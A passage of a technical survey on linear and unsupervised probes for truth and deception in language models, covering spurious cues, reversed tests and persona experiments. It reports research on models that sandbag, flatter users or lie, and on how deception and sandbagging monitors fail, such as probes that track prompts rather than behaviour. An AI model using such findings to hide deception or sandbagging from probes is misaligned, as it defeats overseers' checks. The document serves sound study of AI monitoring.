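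| Model | Companies, accurate Alice | Companies, anti-capitalist Alice | Other topics, accurate Alice | Other topics, anti-capitalist Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% | 98% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% | 98% | 53% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% | 94% | 90% |

Mistral-7B usually gave the wrong answer about companies, as Alice would, while probes on its activations gave the right one. CCS was meant to classify statements correctly even when the model's output is wrong, as happened here. The result is also evidence against the suggestion that such probes merely reflect the answer the model would give. The drop on other topics is odd, because Alice answers those correctly. The altered examples seem to have confused Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B as well as teaching them her habit.

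There was no comparable effect on the three newer models, so the case that unsupervised probes pick up unstated beliefs looks weaker than it did in 2023.

### Changed prompts and simulated speakers

Cluster normalisation made no real difference when the researchers varied the instructions instead of planting a feature. They used CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements that includes common misconceptions, because they considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. (On TruthfulQA itself, the probes varied too much for any conclusion.) These are the accuracies for Mistral-7B, in per cent:

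| Method | Default prompt | Literal instructions | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top component, either normalisation | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS, ordinary normalisation | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| CCS, cluster normalisation | 65 | 74 | 76 |
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |

A linear probe trained with labels detects truth equally well under all three prompts, so the instructions did not add information about truth to the activations, but they apparently made truth easier to find without labels. The instructions also did not improve the model's own answers, which were 72 per cent correct with the default prompt, 71 per cent with the literal instructions and 65 per cent with the professor prompt.

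Laurito and colleagues say the method brings no improvement because these prompts contain no distracting feature to remove, and because the prompt changes the knowledge feature itself. The scores are also consistent with the method missing a distracting feature. Under the default prompt, some unplanned feature of the statements may compete with truth, and the method would miss it if it didn't form clusters in the averages.

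They say that their method can't distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a speaker it simulates. One reason is algebraic. Let $h$ be the answer that some person would give to each question. A feature for "this person would agree" then has the form $th$, just as truth has the form $ts$. Clustering can remove this feature only if the averages group by that person's answers, and nothing in the method makes that more likely than grouping by the correct answers.

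### A later test with a professor's opinion

In an independent test in 2026, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* applied cluster normalisation to school mathematics problems on Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt gave a correct and an incorrect solution and said that a professor had named a particular answer, which matched one of the two at random. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve accuracy over ordinary normalisation for either CCS or the top-component method. The researchers did not test it on their other datasets.

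A likely reason is the wording of the opinion. In the film reviews, Alice always says one of two words, so the averages can fall into two groups. The professor names a different number in nearly every problem. The distractor there is whether that number matches the first solution, which probably affects the averages much less than the subject of the problem does. If so, cluster normalisation works best on distractors that repeat the same few words, which are also the easiest for a person to notice.

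### Paraphrases and erasure

Another approach asks what truth has that a distractor lacks. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, started from the observation that a claim keeps its truth value when someone rewords it. Its method, VINC-S, extends the top-component method. For each claim it takes several paraphrases, averages their activations, and looks for the direction that maximises a weighted sum of four quantities:

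- variance, meaning how widely the averaged positive and negative copies spread along the direction;
- invariance, which penalises differences between paraphrases of the same claim;
- negative covariance, which rewards positive and negative copies for lying on opposite sides;
- supervision, an optional term that rewards separation between labelled true and false examples.

Each quantity is quadratic in the direction's weights, so the best direction is the top eigenvector of a single matrix. Unlike CCS, the method has no random starting point, so it gives the same result each time.

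Paraphrasing can expose a distractor only if it changes that distractor. If all the rewordings of a review end in "Banana", the invariance term does not penalise a probe for detecting that word. Similarly, a faithful paraphrase of a prompt that states Alice's opinion keeps that opinion. The term should therefore reduce a probe's reliance on incidental wording but do little about its reliance on stated opinions.

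EleutherAI tested VINC-S on models fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder ones with Bob. Averaged over all layers, the AUROC was 0.648 for the best VINC-S settings, 0.611 for the top-component method, and 0.63 for a simple supervised probe that uses the difference between the mean activations of true and false examples. Paraphrase invariance helped slightly at best, and the term for opposite sides was harmful. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". The benchmark contains no planted random words or stated opinions, so these results don't show whether paraphrases help against them.

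Variance proved important in these tests, although EleutherAI had suspected it would be useless because nothing about truth requires it. *Three Concrete Challenges* reports a similar result for ensembles of many probes. Rescaling every probe's scores to the same variance, so that the most salient directions could not dominate, lowered accuracy on the problems with the professor's opinion. It seems that these methods find truth in large part because it is salient, although relying on salience also makes them pick up distractors.

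A researcher who knows what the distractor is can remove it with concept erasure. LEACE, the best-known linear method, makes the smallest change to the activations, measured by squared distance, that stops a linear probe from predicting the unwanted label better than a constant guess would. EleutherAI used LEACE in VINC-S to erase information about which copy of a pair an activation came from and which paraphrase it belonged to.

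Erasing "Banana" from the whole dataset would not solve the problem with contrast pairs. LEACE makes the average activation the same for "Banana" and "Shed" texts. In the worked example, this removes $b\,\mathbf{w}$, the word's own direction, which cancels within each pair anyway. The XOR term $tb\,\mathbf{v}$ averages zero in both groups because half of the copies end in each answer, so LEACE leaves it in place. Erasing the word separately from the positive and negative copies would remove this term. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) draws a related distinction between erasing an attribute globally and erasing it within each stratum of a task.

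Evidence from other uses of erasure is fairly encouraging. In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), LEACE removed information about the source or language of documents from their embeddings (vectors that summarise a text), and it helped more when the unwanted feature lay along a dominant direction. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) found that LEACE reliably made features less salient and harder to learn, whereas more elaborate quadratic methods backfired. But erasure removes whatever the labels specify. When *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied a similar method, RLACE, to correctness, the AUROC for correct answers on Mistral-7B fell from 0.918 to 0.498. If a distractor label correlates with truth, erasing the distractor would also remove some of the information about truth.

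### Listing the candidates instead of removing them

Schouten and Bloem do the opposite of cluster normalisation and look for every direction that separates the two copies of a pair. They rank directions by how much more the pair differences vary along them than the activations do. One score far above the rest suggests that the pairs differ in a single feature, and several high scores suggest that they differ in more than one. On Llama-2-7b, the scores were more evenly spread for the datasets where CCS was unreliable.

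One of these was COPA, a test of everyday reasoning about causes and effects, on which two directions stood out. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme values along the top direction and found that it tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, a distractor nobody had planted. For example, the possible answers for "The host served dinner to his guests" are that the guests went hungry or that they were gracious. The next direction predicted the correct answer with 70 per cent accuracy, compared with a median of 55 per cent for CCS and 68 per cent for its best run.

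In the simpler top-component analysis too, truth often appeared just below the first component. For statements about cities, the first component was near chance at the final full stop, but the second was 97 per cent accurate. For number comparisons, the fourth component was the first to track truth, with 94 per cent accuracy. Keeping a short list of directions can therefore retain a truth direction that would be lost by keeping only the first. Someone still has to identify it, either by using labels or by reading examples and judging what they have in common.

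## Cues for correctness in ordinary datasets, and tests that remove them

Random words did little harm to supervised probes. However, many ordinary datasets contain proxies for correctness that nobody added deliberately, and training with labels makes a probe more likely to use them.

Proxies for correctness come mainly from an answer's wording and from the text before it. For example, someone correcting a myth often begins with "No", while someone repeating it just states it. An instruction to lie can also act as a proxy if it precedes every lie in the dataset and none of the honest answers. Wording is easier to check because a simple classifier can measure it without a language model. An instruction to lie is harder to separate from lying because it also changes what the model does.

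### Negations in TruthfulQA

Researchers have often trained truth probes on TruthfulQA. In the version its creators released in 2025, each of the 790 questions has one correct and one incorrect answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) tested whether style alone reveals which answer is correct. It measured six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its length, the average length of its words, and how varied its words are.

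In this benchmark, 25 per cent of the true answers open with a negation, against 6 per cent of the false ones. "Nothing" appears in 61 true answers and in no false ones. A logistic regression given only the six features, and not the question, classified 68.9 per cent of the answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. Removing the two negation features lowered the AUROC to 0.592.

The six features contain no facts, so this result is easier to interpret than results from tests that hide the question but keep the full answer. A fine-tuned language model scored 83 per cent on one such test, which Namjoo and colleagues cite. But a language model can often recognise a true statement without seeing the question, so that score may reflect knowledge as well as style.

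Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a negative answer often suits a question about a misconception. For example, nothing in particular happens to people who break a mirror. The imbalance is therefore not exactly a mistake in the benchmark, but a probe that detected only negation would do fairly well on TruthfulQA and fail on any topic where the myth is the negative claim.

The same six features work even better on some other benchmarks. On HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with invented ones, they reach an AUROC of 0.973, largely because the invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. On MedHallu, a medical benchmark of the same kind, they reach 0.821. They are almost useless on BoolQ, at 0.525.

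Probes on activations can benefit from such differences too. In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura studied probes meant to detect whether an answer agrees with a source document. They gave the model the answer alone, then the answer with its question, then both with the document. On questions about long financial documents, a probe did almost perfectly with all three, but the answer alone accounted for 80.6 per cent of its advantage over the baseline. Checking an answer against a document requires the document, so most of that advantage must have come from something else. On TruthfulQA, the answer alone was much less informative, and adding the question helped modestly but consistently.

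### Pruning the benchmark and retraining the probes

Namjoo and colleagues also developed a procedure, Audit-Prune, that removes the pairs of answers that contribute most to the imbalance. For pair $i$ and feature $f$, let $\Delta z_{i,f}$ be the feature's value in the correct answer minus its value in the incorrect one, in standard deviations. Let $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ be the average gap across the dataset and $\beta_f$ the weight that the six-feature classifier gives the feature. The pair's score is

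$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\,\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

The last factor is 1 when the feature differs between the pair's correct and incorrect answers in the same direction as in the dataset overall, and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose true answers generally contain more negations and more words, and the classifier's weights for these features are 0.6 and 0.1. If a pair's correct answer is two standard deviations higher on negations but one lower on length, negation adds $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ to the score and length adds nothing.

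Audit-Prune removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats these steps until the AUROC is at most 0.53. It then puts back any pair that does not push the AUROC above that limit. This left 476 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.528. Without refitting, removing pairs in an order fixed at the start never brought the AUROC below 0.583.

Pruning also changes the mix of subjects. Only 6 of the 22 pairs about superstitions remained, compared with 78 of the 100 in the general "misconceptions" category, presumably because the correct answer to so many questions about superstitions is "nothing happens". The smaller benchmark has a weaker cue, but it also contains fewer of the questions for which the cue was appropriate.

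To see how the imbalance affects probes, the researchers trained linear classifiers on activations from nine models, using the full benchmark, random subsets of 476 pairs, or the pruned set. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new questions with the cues reversed, so that the false answer opened with a negation, hedged and ran longer, while the true answer was a short, plain assertion. The table shows the percentage of questions on which a probe scored the true answer higher (guessing gives 50), for the five models where pruning made a statistically significant difference and one where it didn't.

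| Model | Full benchmark | Random 476 pairs | Pruned 476 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 24.2 | 45.0 |
| BGE-large | 34.4 | 34.7 | 45.8 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 33.2 | 58.0 |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8 | 45.6 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 49.2 | 57.3 |

After training on all of TruthfulQA, the Llama probe scored the false answer higher than the true one in almost three-quarters of the pairs. Training on random subsets did no better, so the improvement came from which pairs the researchers removed. This is good evidence that probes trained on TruthfulQA partly learn its style.

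A weakness of the reversed test is that some of its false answers are hard to parse. The instructions for generating them include "Never do ostriches resist burying their heads" as a good example. An automated check suggested that the restyling had changed the meaning of 40 of the false answers, though the researchers verified the truth of every pair themselves. A small model may misread such sentences, which could lower all the scores but can't easily explain why pruning the training data raised them.

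Pruning did not make these classifiers reliable truth probes. The Llama probe remained below 50 per cent, and on a separate set of 131 factual questions with naturally worded answers, pruning made no significant difference for any of the nine models. Probes trained on the pruned data scored between 48 and 67 per cent on those questions. The classifier with only the six style features, trained on the same data, scored 68 per cent, so success on those questions is not evidence that a probe has found truth.

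### Training on many datasets

The poor transfer from TruthfulQA was already known. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA using Llama-2-7b-chat. The probe was 82.3 per cent accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54.4 per cent on eight other datasets. They suspected that it had overfitted to patterns in one dataset, and tried to prevent this by training on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task. Training on many datasets should favour truth, which should help on all of them, over patterns specific to one.

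The new probes averaged about 70 per cent on the same eight datasets, though they had not been trained on those kinds of tasks. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 64.8 per cent. Training on ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as training on 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each.

Using varied datasets helps only against cues that differ between them. Many of the original datasets had no false answers, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write most of the missing ones, including those for TriviaQA, one of the eight test sets. A probe that learned to distinguish GPT-4's writing from the original answers could use the same cue on a new task. The gain in accuracy is real, but it doesn't show that the feature the datasets share is truth.

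More recent results on Llama-3.3-70B support training on varied data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on several types of factual truth transferred well between those types but failed to detect sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the types together, including sycophancy, did well on all of them, but this approach requires labelled examples of each kind of lie in advance.

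### Instructions that predict the label

Researchers often train deception probes on true facts that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest, so the instruction alone determines the label. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* examines how much the wording of these instructions matters. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens used, and compared the probes' AUROCs on three sets of deceptive and honest replies.

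The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in the probes' performance. The layer explained 2.7 per cent, the set of facts 2.5 and the choice of tokens 0.6. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0 per cent.

Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes capture the intent to deceive. They argue that changing the instruction changes the type of intent, while changing the facts changes only the topic. They also found that specialised instructions help with particular kinds of deception. On a test in which models face pressure to contradict facts they know, the standard instruction pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, and a pair about lying under pressure gave 0.697. In synthetic tests of 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe ranked among the top three in eight cases, compared with an average of three cases if the probes were ranked at random.

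The probe may instead learn to recognise the instruction. That would produce the same dependence on instruction pairs, since each pair would train a detector for a different kind of instruction. The synthetic test does not separate the two explanations either. The researchers produced its deceptive replies by prompting a model to deceive in the way being tested, so the test prompts described the same behaviour as the training prompts in different words.

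The 70.6 per cent figure also depends on how widely the experimenters varied each factor. The instructions ranged from white lies to forgery and concealment, but the sets of facts differed only in subject and sentence structure, and the probes came from only three layers. A wider choice of layers or training texts might have increased their share of the variance.

Some of the errors fit neither explanation neatly. The standard probe flagged many innocent pieces of fiction as deceptive. It also flagged a truthful reply from a model told to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when a role calls for a lie. It may also have reacted to the role itself.

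Cases where a model is told to lie but answers correctly give better evidence about what such probes detect. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, told Gemma 3 models to give false answers, but 29 to 41 per cent of their answers were correct. The probe did not distinguish these correct answers from lies. On the 4-billion-parameter model, its AUROC against honest answers was 0.998 for the lies and 0.999 for the correct answers given under the deceptive prompt. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 1.000 and 0.998.

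So the probe was not detecting whether the answer was false. Kumar notes that it may have detected an intent to deceive or the type of prompt. The prompt is the simpler explanation because it was present every time, though a model could in principle intend to lie and fail. Kumar also found that probes failed when the model answered in unfamiliar styles, such as slang or sarcasm, and that training on several other styles restored an average AUROC of about 0.98. The signal therefore does not depend on one style of writing, but the probe could still have been detecting the prompt, which differed between the two classes.

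Jayabahu tested such probes on the secret-bit game and reports that they did not rank the model's actual lies consistently. This counts against using them as general lie detectors, whether they track a particular kind of intent or only the wording of an instruction.

### Irrelevant sentences before a claim

Text before an answer can affect a probe's output even when that text contains no instruction. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) placed various sentences before a claim and measured how much the probe's output changed. Some change is appropriate when the sentence is relevant to the claim. For example, the claim that New York's shortest days are in December becomes more likely after a statement that December is during the winter there. An unrelated sentence should make no difference.

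They tested Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on school science questions and on SNLI, a dataset of claims about pictures. The models never saw the pictures, so they had to rely on a description placed before the claim. Let $p(h)$ be the probe's probability for a claim on its own, $p(h;q^+)$ its probability after a relevant statement, and $p(h;q')$ its probability after an unrelated one. The error score for unrelated text is

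$$E_2 = \frac{|p(h;q')-p(h)|}{|p(h;q^+)-p(h)|}$$

If a relevant statement raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.80 and an unrelated one lowers it to 0.35, the score is $0.15/0.30 = 0.5$. A score of 1 means both kinds of text have equally large effects. A similar score, $E_1$, uses a statement whose letters the researchers replaced with random ones.

These results are for logistic regression on Llama-2-7b, at the layer where it was most accurate. Accuracy is measured on claims that follow a relevant statement.

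| Dataset | Training texts | Accuracy | $E_1$, scrambled text | $E_2$, unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Claims alone | 93% | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Science | Claims after a relevant statement | 96% | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Pictures | Claims alone | 85% | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| Pictures | Claims after a relevant statement | 95% | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Accuracy alone does not reveal this problem. A probe trained only on science claims was 93 per cent accurate when relevant statements preceded the claims, but meaningless strings of letters changed its output about as much as those statements did. Training with relevant statements roughly halved the errors.

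Some of the "unrelated" science sentences may have been related to the claim, because they came from a list of facts that had looked potentially relevant. The picture dataset avoids this problem by explicitly labelling the unrelated sentence as a description of a different picture, and the errors on it were just as large.

The errors may come partly from the model, not only from the probe. When Schouten and colleagues measured the model's preference between the words "correct" and "incorrect", they found similar errors, 0.96 for scrambled text and 0.90 for unrelated text on the science questions. They also shifted the activations of a relevant statement along the probe's direction in Llama-2-13b, which changed the probability of the next claim in the expected direction, by up to about ten percentage points. The probe's direction therefore seems to play some part in how the model uses context,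 even though irrelevant context also affects it.

The picture dataset also contains a wording cue, because people can often guess whether a claim is true without the description. On this dataset, the logistic regression trained on claims alone gave claims that follow from a description an average probability that rose from 0.50 to 0.67 when the prompt affirmed the description and, unexpectedly, to 0.75 when the prompt called it incorrect. Schouten and colleagues think the wording cue affected this probe.

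### What a fall in score means

One way to test whether a probe depends on some piece of text is to remove the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports this test on probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out the text that revealed these behaviours, including system prompts and the model's written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. This kind of filtering is already standard in evaluations of monitors that read only a model's output.

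The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the probes' AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging it was 0.51, which is almost chance, compared with 0.89.

The most direct explanation is that the probes had learned to detect the revealing text. If a system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, a probe can predict sandbagging just by detecting that instruction. Such a probe has no advantage over a program that reads the prompt, and it would miss a model that underperforms without being told to.

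But a probe's score can also fall because the model needed the deleted text. Suppose a researcher instructs a model in a system prompt to fail chemistry questions, then deletes the prompt and runs the model on the same wrong answers. Nothing in the new input shows whether the errors are deliberate or the result of ignorance. Even a perfect probe for the model's knowledge would fail, because the model no longer has that information. Similarly, a truth probe on BoolQ should become less accurate if someone deletes the passage that contains the answer.

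The interpretation therefore depends on how the researcher removes the text. If the prompt stays in the model's input and the researcher ignores only the activations at its tokens, the model still has the information, so a fall in the probe's score suggests that the probe relied on those activations. A high score is weaker evidence that the probe doesn't use information from the prompt, because later tokens can carry that information too. Deleting the text before running the model prevents this, but a fall could then also mean that the model lacks knowledge it needs.

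Using models trained to sandbag without saying so avoids part of this difficulty, because the behaviour comes from their weights and there is no text to remove. But a model can behave in a biased way without representing that it is biased, and training may change how it represents the behaviour. The score of 0.51 is strong evidence that the sandbagging probe would be useless on such a model, but weaker evidence about what the probe detected in the original model.

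Jayabahu recommends reporting the scores of one frozen probe across conditions alongside those of probes refitted to each condition. In a removal test, if the frozen probe fails and a refitted one succeeds on held-out data, some useful information remained that the original probe had not learned to use. If both fail, the model may have lost the information or may encode it in a way that a linear probe can't read. A refitted probe can still learn another cue that the filter missed.

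Schouten and colleagues found that even scrambled text can shift a probe's output, so deleting a prompt may lower the score just by changing the context. A further control would be to replace the prompt with neutral text of similar length, which would help separate this effect from the loss of a cue. Scoring all the answers under one shared system prompt serves a similar purpose.

Sometimes a researcher can change the cue and leave the relevant information in place. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* does this for probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Test questions usually have a distinctive format, so the researchers used rewritten prompts and four groups of texts to partly separate format from purpose. The probes responded overwhelmingly to format and failed to generalise across free-form prompts. Missing information is less likely to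 explain this failure than a failure in a deletion test, because the rewriting was meant to change a prompt's format but keep its purpose.

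## Tests in which truth and its proxies point opposite ways

Researchers can check whether a probe tracks truth or a proxy by building a test set in which the suspected proxy accompanies false answers instead of true ones. A probe that tracks truth should do as well as before, while a probe that tracks the proxy should score below chance. Confusion and missing information push scores towards chance, so they can't easily explain a score far below it. Reversing the proxy also preserves information that the model needs, which deleting the proxy may remove.

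Many probes probably track a mixture of truth and its proxies. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a true answer and $-1$ for a false one, and let $z$ be the proxy, coded in the same way. Suppose a probe gives truth the weight $a$ and the proxy the weight $c$:

$$\text{score} = ay + cz + \text{noise}$$

In the training data $z=y$, so the score is $(a+c)y$ and nothing there separates the two weights. In the reversed test $z=-y$. If the noise follows a normal distribution with spread $\sigma$, then

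$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(a-c)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a probe with $a=1$ and $c=2$ has an AUROC of 0.002. Swapping the two weights raises it to 0.998, although the probe still gives the proxy half as much weight as truth. A high score on a reversed test therefore shows that truth outweighs this particular proxy. It doesn't show that the probe ignores the proxy.

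### Negated statements

Adding "not" to a statement is an easy way to reverse its truth value while leaving nearly all the other words in place. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used negation to check the kind of probe that Azaria and Mitchell had introduced, a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear classifier. They trained the probes on LLaMA-30B's activations for true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on a topic left out of training.

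They then negated some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the percentage accuracy of the best of ten probes in each case, at three of the model's 60 layers. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81 | 82 | 83 |
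| Negated facts | 37 | 37 | 41 |
| Negated facts, after extra training | 60 | 57 | 53 |
| Companies | 74 | 77 | 72 |
| Negated companies | 43 | 46 | 56 |
| Negated companies, after extra training | 60 | 63 | 57 |

The probes did only a little better than chance, even though the extra training included both the original versions of the negated test statements and negated statements about the other topic.

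Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not in slightly more general settings. The scores support this conclusion but don't show what the feature is. A probe that ignored "not" would get about 18 per cent of the negated facts right, which is the share of the original facts that it got wrong. The actual scores lie between 18 per cent and chance, so the probes must have responded to the negation in some way.

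In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest a possible proxy for truth, which they call close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, which makes "The city of Beijing is in China" look right. The association is just as close in "The city of Beijing is not in China", which is false. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations separated along the same direction but with true and false swapped. In later layers, the direction for the statements and the direction for their negations were at right angles, and in still later layers they lined up. Marks and Tegmark think the model first computes something like association and then a more abstract feature closer to truth.

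Model size had a similar effect. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in a common direction. So the result of a reversed test can depend on the model and the layer as well as on the probe's training data.

Reversed data can also be used for training. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on statements together with their opposites did better on other datasets. Adding negated statements about cities helped mainly with negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although these comparisons look quite unlike most of the test sets.

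### Likely and unlikely text

A language model learns to predict text, so a supposed truth probe might detect only whether a statement is likely to be written. Marks and Tegmark found that truth correlated with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave a statement, at 0.85 for ordinary statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations. When the statements were negated, the correlations were −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, though it makes the sentence false.

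They also trained a probe on likelihood instead of truth. Its training set contained 10,000 pieces of text that stated no facts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. The probe did well on Spanish translations, where likelihood and truth agree, and worse than chance on datasets where they conflict. Probes trained on truth did much better overall, so the activations must contain information about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

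An intervention on the activations gave a less clear result. Marks and Tegmark shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false translations along various directions and measured how far the model then treated the statements as true. One of their truth directions scored 0.85 and a likelihood direction scored 0.70, where 1 means the model was as confident as it is for statements that are actually true. They suggest the strong correlation between truth and likelihood in these translations may explain the likelihood direction's score. Repeating the intervention on negated translations would help separate truth from likelihood.

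Their definition of truth covers only factual statements. It excludes both correct answers to questions and obedience to a prompt, such as placing Paris in Egypt when the prompt asks for a wrong answer. A probe trained on their datasets therefore gets no examples in which truth and obedience conflict.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Fine-tuning can make a model's own answers contradict the truth. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, introduced models that answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so for 22 + 59 he rejects 81 and accepts 91. In the sentiment dataset, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. The researchers fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets,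 which gave 96 quirky models. EleutherAI also used this kind of model to test VINC-S.

On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe trained on them could learn either. On the questions where Bob disagrees with Alice, an AUROC of 1 means the probe still tracks the truth, and 0 means it tracks Bob's answers.

In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's questions usually kept tracking the truth when the prompt named Bob. In later layers they sometimes tracked the model's output instead. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method then had an AUROC of 0.79, which recovered 75 per cent of the gap between a probe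 trained on Bob's answers (0.53) and one trained and tested on Alice's (0.87).

CCS and the top-component method each recovered 54 per cent in the same test. Neither needs labels, so both could also be trained on Bob's questions, but this lowered their results to 15 and 36 per cent. Their one advantage was that they rarely switched to following the model's output.

In most cases the supervised probes followed truth rather than a strong proxy, the model's own answer, which is encouraging. However, the models were small and the fine-tuning changed them only slightly. Fine-tuning all the weights instead of a small set of added ones reduced the best method's recovery from 76 to 69 per cent in a comparison that left out the largest model.

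Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model was answering as Bob, using only Alice's easy questions as examples of normal behaviour. Their detector flagged unusual combinations of probe outputs across layers and had an average AUROC of 0.95. But a detector could get a perfect score just by picking up on the name. EleutherAI later replaced the two names with two groups of names and tested the detector on names that weren't in its training data.

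The original method did significantly worse, so the name had evidently contributed to its original result, although the researchers thought a name should not affect a good probe. The best of their other detectors had an average AUROC of 0.87 when it scored each example separately, and 0.94 when it could use the whole unlabelled test set.

One of the datasets, a set of science questions, also contained an accidental reversal. The correct label was "true" for over 95 per cent of the easy training examples and "false" for over 95 per cent of the hard test examples. All the detectors performed poorly on it.

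### Giving both answers the same persona

Von Klinski and colleagues have made the most systematic use of reversed tests so far. Their main dataset contains 8,916 answers to questions such as whether the Moon landing was staged. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered each of 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role that contradicts the facts. The 15 roles include five from real life, such as the flat-earther and the astrologer; five from fiction, such as a wizard from the world of Harry Potter; and five from history, such as the medieval physician. The system prompt names the role without telling the model how to answer. A language model and then the first author checked that each pair of answers clearly disagreed.

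The researchers tested eight earlier probes. All are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data:

- plain true and false statements, including negated ones, from two of Marks and Tegmark's topics (the researchers also tested a version that puts these statements into a chat);
- true facts that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest, in one version by Zou and colleagues and another by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues;
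- short scenarios, also used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth;
- honest and deceptive answers about cities, each followed by the question "Did you lie?", a method that Cooney, Africa and Irving introduced in *Did you lie?* (2026);
- DolusChat, the large set of truthful and false replies that Cundy and Gleave used;
- the single question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "yes" and "no";
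- the single question "Are you being deceptive?", answered in the same two ways.

In the original dataset, the system prompt reveals the label. The researchers removed this cue by placing both answers after the same persona prompt. The model now reads "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" before both the statement that the landing was real and the statement that it was faked, so the prompt can't help a probe separate them.

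Three idealised probes show what to expect from the two versions of the data:

| What the probe tracks | AUROC, each answer after its own prompt | AUROC, both after the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 |
| The system prompt alone | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whether the answer suits the current role | 0.5 | 0 |

On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438, close to what a detector of system prompts would score. The "Did you lie?" probe fell further, from 0.901 to 0.328, so it must have ranked many true answers below the false ones. The DolusChat probe hardly changed, from 0.906 to 0.901. Its training data paired a truthful reply with a false reply to the same prompt, so the prompt could not have predicted the label there either.

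Sharing the persona prompt removes a cue, but it also makes the true answer unlikely and out of character, which can push a probe below 0.5. To test whether the drop came only from inserting an answer that the model would not have given, the researchers also placed both answers after the assistant prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991, and most of the other earlier probes also did better than under the shared persona, so inserted text alone doesn't explain the failures.

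### Likelihood, belief and compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues built three further tests, each of which sets truth against one suspected proxy.

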